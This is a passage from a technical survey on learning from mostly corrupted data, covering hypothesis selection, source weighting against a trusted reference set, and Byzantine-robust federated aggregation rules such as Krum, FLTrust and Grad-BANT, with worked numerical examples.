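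(1 − α^k)^N ≤ exp(−Nα^k).

With N = (1/α)^k attempts, the probability that at least one uses only honest data is at least 63%. Tripling the number of attempts raises it to 95%. For α = 0.1 and k = 3, tripling gives a list of 3,000 candidates.

This also sets a minimum amount of trusted data. If a dataset supports M candidates so far apart that no answer is within the permitted error of two of them, k trusted observations can't reliably identify the right one unless (1/α)^k is roughly M or more. The dataset that Chen and colleagues built for their lower bound supports about 27,000 such candidates when α is 0.1 and the permitted error is a quarter of a standard deviation. With four trusted observations, (1/α)^k is 10,000, so any method succeeds at most 37% of the time on at least one of those candidates.

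### Contests between candidates

Hypothesis selection means using fresh trusted data to choose from a list of candidates, usually by comparing them in pairs. Suppose a market researcher wants to know what students drink and has three candidate answers from a survey whose responses are mostly irrelevant. To choose between them, the researcher asks 20 people who are known to be students.

| | Tea | Coffee | Juice |
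|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Candidate B | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Candidate C | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| The 20 students | 45% | 35% | 20% |

*Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (2016) describes the Scheffé test, the standard contest between two candidates. The learner finds the answers to which the first candidate gives a higher probability than the second, then adds up each candidate's probabilities for those answers. The candidate whose total is closer to the observed frequency of those answers wins.

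- A against B: only tea counts. A predicts 50%, B predicts 20%, and the students' figure is 45%, so A wins.
- A against C: tea and juice count. A predicts 70%, C predicts 40%, and the figure is 65%, so A wins again.
- B against C: only juice counts. B predicts 50%, C predicts 10%, and the figure is 20%, so C wins.

The researcher picks A. The test uses these groups of answers because the two predictions differ most on them. That difference is the total variation distance between the candidates, which is 30 percentage points for the first two pairs and 40 for the last.

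A tournament like this is one of two common approaches, according to *Nearly-Linear Time Private Hypothesis Selection with the Optimal Approximation Factor* (2025). The other scores each candidate by how badly its predictions miss and picks the one with the lowest score. If the score is the candidate's worst miss in any contest, A scores 5 points, C 25 and B 30, so this approach also picks A.

Comparing every pair of m candidates takes about m²/2 contests, which is slow when the list is long. A knockout tournament needs only m − 1. *Data Structures for Density Estimation* (2023) gives a faster version that uses only part of the sample in the early rounds, so its running time grows in proportion to m.

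### Why a logarithm is enough

For Gaussian means, Chen and colleagues use an even simpler contest. The learner projects the trusted observations onto the line through two candidates and averages them, and the candidate closer to that average wins. Only candidates at least 4ε apart compete, where ε is the error of the best candidate on the list. The learner returns any candidate that never loses.

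Suppose the honest data have variance 1 in every direction, and call the best entry μ\*. The midpoint between μ\* and any opponent is at least 2ε from μ\*. The true mean is within ε of μ\*, so along the line it lies at least ε from the midpoint, on the correct side. The average of k trusted observations has a standard deviation of only 1/√k along the line. The chance that it falls on the wrong side is therefore at most exp(−kε²/2). There are fewer than m opponents, so μ\* wins all its contests with probability at least 1 − δ if

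k ≥ 2 log(m/δ)/ε².

Any other undefeated candidate must then be less than 4ε from μ\*, since otherwise the two would have been compared and μ\* would have won. The answer is therefore within 5ε of the truth.

With ε = 1 and a 1% chance of failure, 14 trusted observations are enough for ten candidates and 37 are enough for a million. These numbers don't depend on d, the number of coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates, the average of 25 trusted observations is typically 20 standard deviations from the true mean, but along any one line it is off by only about 0.2 standard deviations. If one of ten candidates is within 1 standard deviation of the true mean, those 25 observations are almost certainly enough to find one within 5.

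A list can still be too long to be useful. With d = 100 coordinates and α = 0.1, the crude method of averaging random groups of observations needs about 10^100 entries for an error of 1. Choosing from that list would take about 470 trusted observations, while averaging 100 trusted observations gives the same error without using any corrupted data. To save trusted data in high dimensions, a list has to grow more slowly than exponentially with d.

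### When the corrupted data are worth using

With trusted data alone, the average of k observations has an expected squared error of d/k, so reaching an error of ε takes about d/ε² observations.

A short list does far better at first. For Gaussian data, a list of order 1/α candidates has an error of order √log(1/α). With these values, the formula for k gives a number that doesn't grow as α falls, so a handful of trusted observations is enough to choose. But further trusted observations don't improve the answer, because it can't be better than the best entry on the list. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that typical semi-verified guarantees have this weakness. With 10,000 coordinates and α = 0.1, the list's error is about 1.5, ignoring constants. Trusted data alone reach that error with about 4,300 observations, so the list doesn't help beyond that number.

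The longer, more accurate lists of 2025 remove this plateau. Chen and colleagues combined theirs with the contest above, and their corollary needs on the order of

log L/ε² trusted observations, where L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²)).

Substituting L gives log²(1/α)/ε⁴. This is smaller than d/ε² only if

d > log²(1/α)/ε²,

up to a constant factor. The table shows the two requirements for α = 0.1 and 10,000 coordinates, ignoring constants.

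| Error ε | Trusted observations with corrupted data | Trusted observations alone | Corrupted data help if d exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85 | 40,000 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 53,000 | 1 million | 530 |
| 0.01 | 530 million | 100 million | 53,000 |

At high accuracy, the list becomes so long that choosing from it takes more trusted data than estimating the mean directly. Lowering the inlier fraction α has a much milder effect on the amount of trusted data needed. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the first column of requirements by nine.

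The ignored constants are large, however. The contest's winner can be five times as far from the truth as the best candidate, so for a final error of 0.5, the list must contain a candidate within 0.1 of the truth. That multiplies the logarithm of the list's length by 25 and the contest's 1/ε² factor by another 25, which raises the break-even point in the first row from 21 coordinates to about 13,000. A sharper selection rule would lower this figure, but 21 is not a practical threshold.

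The real obstacle is the amount of corrupted data. The corollary requires at least

d^(O(log L)) + exp(L)

untrusted observations. With the unknown constants set to 1, α = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and 10,000 coordinates, the first term is about 10^85. L itself is about 1.6 billion, so the second term is a number with roughly 700 million digits. An organisation that holds 85 trusted records and a few million doubtful ones therefore can't use this theorem.

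### Known corruption rates

The semi-verified model has two kinds of data, trusted and doubtful. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat it as a special case of their model of known corruption rates, where λᵢ is the rate for observation i. Trusted observations have λᵢ = 0. The learner needs only upper bounds on the rates that are correct to within a constant factor.

Their results depend on one quantity. Let N(t) be the number of observations whose corruption rate is at most t, and define

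f(λ, k) = min over t of k/N(t) + t².

Here k is a parameter of the formula, not the size of the reference set. The first term is the sampling error from using only those N(t) observations, and the second is the error that corruption at rate t can cause. Raising the cut-off t lowers the first term by admitting more data, but it also raises the second.

For distributions confined to a ball of radius r, the smallest achievable expected squared error is r² · f(λ, 1), up to a constant factor. Suppose there are 100 clean observations and 10,000 with a corruption rate of 0.9. Using only the clean observations gives 1/100 = 0.01, while using all of them gives 1/10,100 + 0.81, or about 0.81. The smaller value, 0.01, is f, so a learner can discard 99% of the data and still be within a constant factor of the best possible error. Including the larger set would help only if its corruption rate were below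 about 10%; at 5%, f would fall to about 0.0026.

The lower bound comes from a coin-toss argument. Suppose every honest observation is +r or −r, and +r comes up either 45% or 55% of the time. If the truth is 45%, the corrupter makes its own observations +r about 50.6% of the time. Since 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 50.6% is 50%, the large set looks like fair coin tosses. The corrupter can produce the same result if the truth is 55%, so those 10,000 observations contain no information about which it is. The 100 clean tosses would give about 45 or about 55 results of +r, each with a standard deviation of 5, so even the best guess is wrong about one time in six. The two possible means are −0.1r and +0.1r, so a squared error of order 0.01r² is unavoidable.

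### Do the two results conflict?

One theorem lets a learner discard the corrupted data, while the other uses that data to eliminate the need for nearly all the trusted observations. The two theorems make different assumptions about the honest data.

The theorem on bounded distributions makes no assumption about shape, but it describes a problem that high dimension doesn't make harder. Observations in a ball of radius r have a total variance of at most r² in any dimension, so the average of 100 clean ones has a squared error of at most r²/100. For a Gaussian with variance 1 in each of d coordinates, the total variance is d, and the same average has a squared error of d/100. Chen and colleagues' saving comes from avoiding that factor of d, which the bounded problem doesn't have.

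Chaudhuri and colleagues also prove a theorem for Gaussians, with f(λ, d) in place of f(λ, 1), but it holds only if f(λ, d) is below some small constant. The constant can't be more than 1/4, because if every corruption rate were one half, estimation would be impossible, yet f would approach 1/4 as the dataset grew. In the example, the large set can't meet the condition, because t² alone is 0.81. The clean set meets it only if d/100 is below 1/4, so the data must have fewer than 25 coordinates.

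In that range, corrupted data can do little to reduce the need for trusted data. With 100 trusted observations and unlimited corrupted data, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a squared error of log(1/α)/√100, or about 0.23, ignoring constants. With fewer than 25 coordinates, the trusted data alone do about as well or better. With 10,000 coordinates, the trusted data alone have a squared error of 100, so corrupted data could help enormously, but the Gaussian theorem of Chaudhuri and colleagues doesn't apply there, and Chen and colleagues' method would need far more than 10,000 corrupted observations.

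The two Gaussian results do overlap when there is more trusted data. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the best squared error lies between f(λ, d)/√d and f(λ, d), up to constants. With 10,000 coordinates and 53,000 trusted observations, those bounds are about 0.0019 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues' figure of 0.01 falls between them and is well below the error from discarding the corrupted data.

Chaudhuri and colleagues leave open the gap of √d between their upper and lower bounds, both for Gaussian means and for linear regression, where the bounds have the same form. They expected that neither bound would be right for every pattern of rates. The upper bound grows without limit as d increases, although the methods of 2017 had already achieved errors independent of d in the semi-verified case. The lower bound is too low when all the rates are equal. Chen and colleagues' later result nearly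 closes the gap for one pattern. When the number of trusted observations is a fixed multiple of d, their squared error is of order log(1/α)/√d, which matches the lower bound for fixed α. This result assumes practically unlimited corrupted data, so it doesn't establish what error is achievable with a dataset of realistic size.

Discarding data above a cut-off may also be too crude in practice. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose estimators that give each observation a weight that depends on its corruption rate. These estimators sometimes did better than a cut-off in preliminary tests on synthetic data, and the researchers think they may help close the gap.

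### Trusted answers to chosen questions

So far the trusted observations have been a random sample. In crowdsourcing, a learner can instead choose which questions to ask an expert, and several workers can answer the same question.

Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, consider a learner who wants to train a classifier from labels supplied by a large pool of workers. A share α of the workers give the wrong label for any given example with probability at most η, and the rest may answer in any way and may collude. The learner can also ask an expert who is always right. A majority vote is no help when most workers are unreliable, and that can happen without malice. Zeng and Shen cite a study in which more than 60% of respondents agreed, with high confidence, that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (It is Harrisburg.)

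The method relies on a limit to how many workers can agree on a wrong label. On average, at least a fraction (1 − η)α of the pool gives the correct label, so a wrong label can get at most 1 − (1 − η)α of the votes. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.01, that limit is about 80%. If 85% of the workers agree on a label, it must be correct, and the learner doesn't need the expert. If only 70% agree, the learner queries the expert and removes everyone who was wrong, which is either 30% or 70% of the pool.

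Each question that needs the expert therefore removes at least about a fifth of the remaining workers, but only about 1% of the reliable ones. Ignoring sampling error, five such questions raise the reliable share from 20% to above one half, so a majority vote starts to work. Corrupt workers can avoid removal only by answering correctly so often that their votes do no harm.

The theorem requires η to be below α/16, which is 1.25% for α = 0.2, so the reliable workers have to be very reliable. An earlier method from 2017 required them to be perfect. In return, the number of expert answers needed depends on α but not on how accurate the classifier has to be, and the average number of worker labels per training example also stays constant. In the Gaussian problem, by contrast, the amount of trusted data needed rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

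The setting is easier in two ways. The corrupt workers control only the labels, while the examples are genuine, so Zeng and Shen need no assumption about how the examples are distributed. The learner can also test the same worker on questions of its choice, which isn't possible when each rater has judged only a few items.

Zeng and Shen also let workers compare two examples and say which is more likely to be positive. A junior doctor may be able to tell which of two patients is sicker but not whether either needs intensive care. With comparisons, the number of labels the crowd must give grows with the logarithm of d/ε instead of with d/ε itself, up to logarithmic factors, where d is now the VC dimension of the classifiers and ε the permitted error rate. The total number of questions doesn't fall, because comparisons replace the missing labels, but the number of expert answers still doesn't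 depend on the size of the training set.

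## How can a reference set separate honest sources from corrupted ones?

Zeng and Shen's learner finds unreliable workers by asking an expert about selected examples. Often, though, a learner can't ask new questions and has only a dataset from each source and a small reference set. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) gave an early method for this case. They compare each source's data with the reference set, give more weight to the sources that agree with it, and train one predictor on the weighted data.

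### Measuring how much a source disagrees

The comparison uses the discrepancy, which Konstantinov and colleagues later applied to pairs of sources. Here it compares a source with the target distribution, the one that the reference set comes from. Let Lᵢ(h) be the expected loss of a predictor h on source i, and L(h) its expected loss on the target distribution. The discrepancy of source i is

dᵢ = max |Lᵢ(h) − L(h)|,

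where the maximum runs over all the predictors the learner is considering. It is large if some predictor does well on one distribution and badly on the other.

The learner estimates dᵢ from average losses on the two datasets. For yes-or-no questions, it can find the largest gap by flipping every label in the source's dataset, merging the result with the reference set, and looking for the predictor with the lowest sum of error rates on the two parts. The discrepancy is 1 minus that sum. If all of a source's labels are wrong, flipping them makes them right, so a good predictor fits both parts and the discrepancy is close to 1. If the source's dataset is identical to the reference set, a predictor that is right about an example in one part is wrong about its flipped copy in the other, so the error rates always add up to 1 and the discrepancy is 0.

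The trick works if every predictor's opposite is also among the candidates. Minimising the number of errors exactly is usually too slow, so Konstantinov and Lampert minimised the squared error instead. This substitution may miss the predictor with the largest gap and make a source look better than it is.

### From a bound to a set of weights

Let wᵢ be the weight of source i, with all weights at least 0 and adding up to 1, and let mᵢ be its number of examples. The learner picks the predictor ĥ with the lowest weighted average loss on the sources' data. Konstantinov and Lampert proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

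L(ĥ) ≤ L(h\*) + 4 Σ wᵢRᵢ + 2 Σ wᵢdᵢ + 6M √(log(4/δ)/2) · √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ).

- L(h\*) is the loss of the best available predictor, which no choice of weights can improve.
- Rᵢ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the candidate predictors can fit random noise on mᵢ examples. It typically shrinks like 1/√mᵢ.
- Σ wᵢdᵢ is the weighted average discrepancy.
- The last term is sampling error, where M is the largest possible loss. It is smallest when the weights are proportional to the sizes of the datasets.

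For any predictor, the weighted loss on the sources differs from the loss on the target by at most Σ wᵢdᵢ. The discrepancy term has a factor of 2 because corrupted data can make the chosen predictor look better than it is and the best predictor look worse, each by up to that amount.

To choose the weights, Konstantinov and Lampert minimise the parts of the bound that depend on them. They drop the Rademacher term, which they expect to be similar for all sources, and are left with

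Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ√(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ).

The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set, and the second favours using a lot of data. The parameter λ sets the balance between them. Konstantinov and Lampert choose λ by cross-validation. They try several values and keep the one whose trained model best predicts held-out parts of the reference set.

Suppose three sources have 100 examples each and discrepancies of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6. The table shows the best weights for three values of λ. Its last column gives the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same sampling error.

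| λ | Weights | Average discrepancy | Equivalent examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.54, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.33 | 250 |
| 100 | 0.35, 0.32, 0.32 | 0.42 | 299 |

As λ grows further, the weights approach one third each, which amounts to merging the datasets.

Each source's weight is proportional to mᵢ(c − dᵢ), where c is a cut-off that rises with λ, and sources with dᵢ above c get no weight. At λ = 1 the cut-off is 0.2, which excludes the two bad sources. It rises to 0.6 at λ = 5 and about 0.96 at λ = 10.

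The choice of λ matters more when a large majority of sources are corrupted. If there were 200 bad sources instead of two, each with a discrepancy of 0.6, the good source would still get all the weight for any λ below 5. But at λ = 10 its weight would be about 5%, down from 54% with two bad sources, because spreading weight over so many sources greatly reduces sampling error. The learner therefore depends on the reference set both to measure the discrepancies and to choose a small enough λ.

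The bound is more useful for choosing weights than for guaranteeing a low error rate. With all the weight on the first source and δ = 0.05, the discrepancy term is 0.2 and the sampling term is about 0.89. Their sum exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, so the bound is uninformative. With 10,000 examples per source, the sampling term would fall to about 0.09. The theorem also assumes that the weights are fixed in advance and uses the true discrepancies, but the algorithm estimates the discrepancies and chooses the weights from the same data.

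### Tests with up to 59 corrupted sources out of 59

Konstantinov and Lampert first tested the method on classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Each test targeted one book, with 100 of its reviews as the reference set and 500 for testing. Ten other products supplied 100 reviews each, and the number of these that were not books, but items such as USB drives and mobile apps, varied from zero to ten. The reviews of these items were corrupted only in the sense that they were about a different kind of product.

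Over 1,000 repetitions for each mix, source weighting had a lower average error than merging all the data. It also did better than training on the reference set alone, except when all ten products were non-books, where the two were about equal. Methods that trained a predictor on each source and took a median did reasonably well when at most half of the products were non-books, but did worse than the other methods when more than half were.

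A larger test used each of 957 products in turn as the target and all the others as sources, which gave the learner 95,600 source reviews. Source weighting had an average error of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for the reference set alone and 31.2% for all the data merged. A simple alternative, rescaling each source's features to the same mean and spread before merging, had an error of 29.8%. These differences are several times the standard errors of about 0.2 points, but source weighting's 1.2-point improvement over the reference set alone is modest for so much extra data.

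The test with the clearest corrupted majority used 37,322 photographs of animals. The task was to predict one of 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black. In each run, Konstantinov and Lampert divided 30,000 of the images into 60 groups of 500 and used one group as the reference set and the other 59 as sources. They then corrupted some of the sources in one of six ways:

- giving every image the same label
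- shuffling the labels
- shuffling the features
- blurring the images
- setting 30% of the pixels to black or white
- swapping the red and blue channels

The 85 attributes and six kinds of corruption gave 510 combinations for each number of corrupted sources, and each combination was run 100 times. For each alternative method, the table shows how many of the 510 combinations had significantly lower error with source weighting, meaning that its average error was lower by more than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations. The geometric median combines one predictor from each source.

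| Corrupted sources | Reference set alone | All data merged | Geometric median | Rescaled and merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 59 (17%) | 505 | 115 | 32 | 107 |
| 30 of 59 (51%) | 487 | 370 | 338 | 416 |
| 50 of 59 (85%) | 442 | 468 | 504 | 478 |
| 55 of 59 (93%) | 325 | 479 | 502 | 487 |
| 59 of 59 (100%) | 0 | 484 | 497 | 482 |

All the remaining comparisons in the table were ties. With 55 corrupted sources, only four were honest, but the method still gained something useful from them in 325 of the 510 combinations. When every source was corrupted, the method did about as well as the reference set alone, which is the best that could be expected in that case.

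Shuffled labels were the hardest type of corruption to handle. With 50 corrupted sources, source weighting beat using the reference set alone for 56 of the 85 attributes when labels were shuffled, compared with 76 to 78 for each of the other five types of corruption.

Source weighting has little advantage over merging when the corruption is light. In a variant where all 59 sources were corrupted but only a fifth of each one's images were altered, source weighting beat the reference set alone in 404 of 510 combinations but beat merging in only one. Weighting individual examples instead lets a learner keep the good part of a partly corrupted source. *Importance Reweighting for Biquality Learning* (2020) does this, and in its test on one dataset the error stayed stable as the quality of the untrusted labels fell. However, a quarter of that dataset was trusted, far more than the one group in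 60 used for the animal photographs.

In these tests, Konstantinov and Lampert corrupted randomly chosen sources in a fixed way, without considering how the learner would respond, so none of the tests involved an adversary who tried to pass as honest.

### Weighting language-model data

Newer work on language models drops the discrepancy and judges source weights by the performance of the model trained with them. *ScaleBiO* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searches for the weights that give the trained model the lowest loss on a trusted validation set, which serves as the reference set. This is a bilevel problem because each choice of weights leads to a different trained model. Training a new model for every choice would take far too much compute.

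ScaleBiO avoids this by training two copies of the model. One copy learns only from the weighted training data, while the other also learns from the reference set. A source gains weight if the second copy predicts its data better than the first does, relative to the other sources. The algorithm keeps updating the two copies and the weights together.

Pan and colleagues tested this with a corrupted majority, using GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and Alpaca, a set of instructions with example responses. One source had 1,000 clean examples, and the other had 9,000 in which a single full stop replaced the response. The reference set had another 1,000 clean examples. ScaleBiO gave the corrupted source very little weight. In a subtler test, the 9,000-example source had ordinary Alpaca responses, while the 1,000-example source and the reference set had better ones written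 by GPT-4. ScaleBiO again favoured the smaller source.

In *Select-then-differentiate*, Masiha, Shen and colleagues (2026) repeated the full-stop test with their own method. Models with nearly the same training loss can differ a lot on the reference set, so the method trains several candidates, picks the one with the lowest reference loss, and uses it to adjust the weights. It gave the clean source a weight of 0.962, while ScaleBiO gave it 0.922. The test loss was 2.437 with their method, 2.443 with ScaleBiO, and 2.610 with equal weights for the two sources. The two methods' test losses differ by only 0.006, and the results have no error bars, so they don't establish which method is better.

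The test is also easier than a 90% corruption rate suggests. The corrupted responses are just a full stop, which makes them very easy to recognize, and the learner only has to choose between two sources. Equal weights give the clean source half of the influence, although it supplies only a tenth of the examples. Masiha and colleagues didn't compare their method with training on the reference set alone, which was as large as the clean source. These results show that the weights move in the right direction, but not that the untrusted data were worth using.

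### What a corrupted source can get away with

In the bound, a source with weight wᵢ and discrepancy dᵢ adds at most 2wᵢdᵢ to the loss on the target. If a source mislabels 5% of its examples and is otherwise normal, no predictor's error rate on it changes by more than 5 percentage points, so its discrepancy is at most 0.05. Since the weights sum to 1, a learner that uses only sources with discrepancies of at most 0.05 has at most 0.1 added to its loss by these discrepancies, however many of the sources are corrupted. Comparing sources with trusted data doesn't require an honest majority, unlike the filter of Konstantinov and colleagues, which compares sources with one another.

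The discrepancy only measures differences that change the average loss of some candidate predictor. Other differences are harmless, since they can't affect which predictor the learner chooses. But a small change in average loss can hide a large change on a few inputs. Suppose 1% of reviews mention a certain brand and a corrupted source labels all of them negative. The source's discrepancy is at most 0.01, so it easily passes, yet the trained predictor may get every favourable review of that brand wrong.

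The test can also reject useful data. Suppose one source has only positive reviews and another only negative ones, all correctly labelled. A predictor that always predicts "positive" has an error of 0% on the first source, 100% on the second and 50% on a balanced reference set. Both sources therefore have a discrepancy of at least 0.5, although merging them would give a balanced and honest dataset. The bound adds up each source's discrepancy separately, so it doesn't account for discrepancies that cancel when the sources are merged.

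### How large the reference set must be

A few trusted observations can be enough to choose from a short list of candidates, even with thousands of coordinates. Estimating a discrepancy takes more, because the reference set must be large enough to gauge every predictor's error accurately at once.

With 100 features, for instance, a linear predictor can generally fit any labels on up to 101 examples. If a source and the reference set have 50 examples each, some predictor will label every reference example correctly and every source example incorrectly. The estimated discrepancy is then 1, even if the source is honest. In general, the estimation error is of order √(V/m), where m is the size of the reference set and V is the VC dimension, which is 101 here. Ignoring constants, the error is about 0.45 with 500 reference images, and reducing it to 0.05 would take about 40,000.

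Konstantinov and Lampert nevertheless got good results with 500 images and with 100 reviews. This may be partly because the weights depend only on differences between discrepancies. If sampling error raises every dᵢ by 0.3, the objective rises by 0.3 whatever the weights are, so the best weights stay the same.

The reference set itself is an exception, because Konstantinov and Lampert include it among the sources and its discrepancy with itself is always 0. When the reference set is too small, honest sources have high measured discrepancies from it, and the method tends to rely on the reference set alone. Cross-validation may choose a larger λ, but that lets in corrupted sources too. The 2019 paper left open how the gains depend on the size of the reference set. If the reference set is biased as well as small, honest sources can look corrupted no matter how many examples they have.

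### An adversary who has seen the reference set

The theorem assumes that each source's examples are independent draws from some distribution. A corrupter may choose that distribution but can't tailor individual examples to other sources' data. Konstantinov and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that this adversary is weaker than their adaptive one.

A corrupted source that knows the reference set can cheat easily. Suppose the reference set has 100 examples, and an honest source of the same size has an estimated discrepancy of 0.3 by chance. The corrupted source can copy 90 of the reference examples and add ten false ones. The copies contribute equally to the source's average and the reference set's, so the source's discrepancy is at most 0.1, and the learner will trust it more than the honest source. It could use up to 30 false examples and still have a discrepancy no higher than the honest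 source's.

Even then, whatever a source sends, a predictor's average loss on that data differs from its loss on the target by at most the estimated discrepancy plus the sampling error of the reference set. The learner would face the same sampling error if it trained on the reference set alone, so against this adversary, this bound doesn't guarantee anything better than ignoring the sources. Using sources helps because the random errors in honest data average out, and copied examples don't contribute to that averaging.

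Keeping the reference set secret helps, but it complicates the comparison when the sources' data are private. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest that the learner could send the reference set to every source, so that each can compute its own discrepancy without revealing its data. Secure hardware could ensure that the sources compute it correctly, but a corrupted source might still learn what it has to imitate. Alternatively, the learner can keep the reference set and repeatedly ask each source for the gradient of a predictor's loss on its data. A corrupted source could answer these requests honestly and send false gradients once training begins, so checking only before training isn't enough.

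## Can a trusted gradient protect training when most participants attack?

In federated training, a server can check its sources in every round instead of only once at the start. In each round, the server sends the current model to the participants, each participant trains it further on its own data, and the server combines their replies into a new model. The data stay with the participants, so the server can judge each participant only by its messages. A Byzantine participant may send any message, including one designed after seeing everyone else's.

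A message is a list of numbers, one for each parameter of the model. In some methods the message is a gradient, the direction in which the loss on the participant's data rises fastest, and the server moves the model a small step the opposite way. In other methods the message is the change in the parameters after several such steps. Both count as updates below. Federated averaging, the standard rule, takes the mean of all updates, so a single attacker can move the model anywhere.

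### Medians and nearest neighbours

One alternative is to take the median of each parameter separately, but a median gives no protection once most participants are attackers.

Krum, a rule from 2017, selects an update with close neighbours. The server assumes that at most f of the N participants are attackers. It adds up each update's squared distances to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the lowest total (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*).

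Suppose four of ten participants send identical copies of a false update. With f = 4, the server adds up the distances from each update to its four nearest neighbours. Each false update has only three other copies, so its total includes the distance to at least one honest update. With five attackers and f = 5, the server uses only three neighbours, and each false update has four other copies. Its total is therefore zero, which is lower than any honest update's total because honest updates always differ a little.

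Kritharakis and colleagues tested both rules with five attackers among ten participants. When the attackers trained on mislabelled data, Krum's accuracy on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) fell from 97.6% to 48.7%, and the median's fell from 98.4% to 41.3%. Under the same attack, Krum's accuracy stayed at about 60% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. So Krum may withstand an attack by half of the participants, but it no longer protects against a well-chosen one.

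### FLTrust

Cao and colleagues proposed an early way to drop the honest majority in 2020, with a method called FLTrust. The server keeps a small reference set, typically about 100 examples, and computes its own update from it in every round. According to Rassou and Gonzalez (2026), in *FoggyTrust*, it then treats the participants' updates as follows:

1. It computes the cosine of the angle between each update and its own. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
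2. It replaces negative values with zero.
3. It rescales every update to the length of its own, so that nobody gains influence by sending a huge one.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, with the values from step 2 as weights.

Like the discrepancy weights of Konstantinov and Lampert, these weights come from comparing each source with trusted data, but the server recomputes them during training.

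Published accounts disagree about whether FLTrust can withstand a majority of attackers. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that need attackers to be in the minority. *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites Cao and colleagues as showing that FLTrust still works when around 60% of participants attack. None of its four steps depends on an honest majority. If nine of ten participants send updates opposed to the server's, all nine get a weight of zero. Attackers can still cause trouble if their updates partly agree with the server's.

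### Grad-BANT step by step

*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) describes Grad-BANT, a method that replaces the cosine with a score that also takes length into account. Let g₀ be the gradient on the reference set and uᵢ the gradient that participant i sends. The server moves the model by the combined gradient times the step size γ. The constant L limits how quickly the reference gradient can change as the model moves.

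1. The score of participant i is θᵢ = g₀·uᵢ − (Lγ/2)‖uᵢ‖², where g₀·uᵢ is the inner product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) and ‖uᵢ‖ is the length of uᵢ. The second part is the norm penalty.
2. The server clips negative scores to zero.
3. It divides each score by the sum of all scores, which gives weights that add up to 1. It can also blend these with the previous round's weights, so that they change more smoothly.
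4. It moves the model against the weighted sum of the gradients with positive scores. If no score is positive, it leaves the model unchanged.

If the server took a step along uᵢ alone, the reference loss would fall by at least γθᵢ, so a positive score θᵢ guarantees that the step lowers this loss. The inner product estimates the decrease from the slope, and the penalty allows for the curvature a long step might encounter.

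The example uses a model with two parameters, a reference gradient of (1, 0) and Lγ = 0.2. One participant is honest and two attack. The table leaves out the blending with earlier weights.

| Participant | Gradient | Inner product | Penalty | Score | Weight | Weight without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1, 0.2) | 1 | 0.104 | 0.896 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Attacker A | (−5, 0) | −5 | 2.5 | −7.5 | 0 | 0 |
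| Attacker B | (10, 10) | 10 | 20 | −10 | 0 | 0.91 |

Clipping alone deals with attacker A but not attacker B, whose gradient points partly in the right direction and so has a positive inner product. Because that gradient is also long, attacker B would get ten times the weight of the honest participant without the penalty. The combined gradient would then be about (9.2, 9.1), which is 13 times as long as the reference gradient and points 45 degrees away from it. With the penalty, the combined gradient is the honest participant's, (1, 0.2).

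FLTrust would instead shrink B's gradient to length 1 and weight it by 0.42, producing a combined gradient of about (0.87, 0.41).

But Grad-BANT rejected B because of its length, not its direction. If B sent (1, 1), its score would be 0.8 and its weight 0.47, and the combined gradient would be about (1, 0.58). So the method doesn't guarantee that attackers are removed. They can still steer the model, but only along steps that lower the reference loss.

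Shestakov and colleagues also compress the gradients, because the network in their tests has about 11 million parameters. In each round, the server and the participants use the same random matrix to turn every gradient into a shorter list of numbers. This matrix, called a Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, roughly preserves inner products, so the server can still use the scores. Sending a random selection of each gradient's entries doesn't reliably preserve inner products. Grad-BANT's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.8% with a random matrix and 54.6% with a random selection, when messages were a tenth of the full size and 60% of participants flipped labels.

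### What the theorem guarantees

Let f be the honest participants' average loss and α, as before, the honest share. Shestakov and colleagues describe the quality of the reference set with two numbers, written here as a and b, such that

‖g₀ − ∇f‖² ≤ a + b‖∇f‖²

for every possible model, where ∇f is the gradient of f and b is below 1. Without compression, and with a small enough step size, the average of ‖∇f‖² over T rounds is then at most

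4D/(αβγ(1 − b)T) + 2a/(1 − b) + 2Lγh/(1 − b).

Here D is how far the reference loss starts above its minimum, β is the share of each weight that comes from the current round, and h measures how much the honest participants' gradients differ. Compression makes the last term larger and the guarantee probabilistic. A small gradient means that training has nearly settled, but the model may still be inaccurate.

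The first term falls as training continues but is proportional to 1/α, because the progress guaranteed in each round shrinks with the share of honest participants. If we again ignore the blending of weights, the reference loss falls in each round by at least γ times the weighted average of the clipped scores. The weights are proportional to the scores, so this average is at least as high as the plain average over all participants. Attackers can't contribute negatively to the plain average, so it is at least α times the average honest score. If one participant in ten is honest, the guaranteed progress per round is a tenth of what it would be if all were honest, and training may need ten times as many rounds.

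More rounds don't reduce the second term, which depends on the mismatch between the reference set and the honest data. If training reaches a model where the reference gradient is zero, every score is zero or negative, so the server stops moving the model, whatever the honest participants send. The condition on a and b allows ‖∇f‖² to be as large as a/(1 − b) there, which is half of the second term. For example, if the error in the reference gradient can have length 0.2, a is 0.04, and training can stop where the true gradient still has length 0.2.

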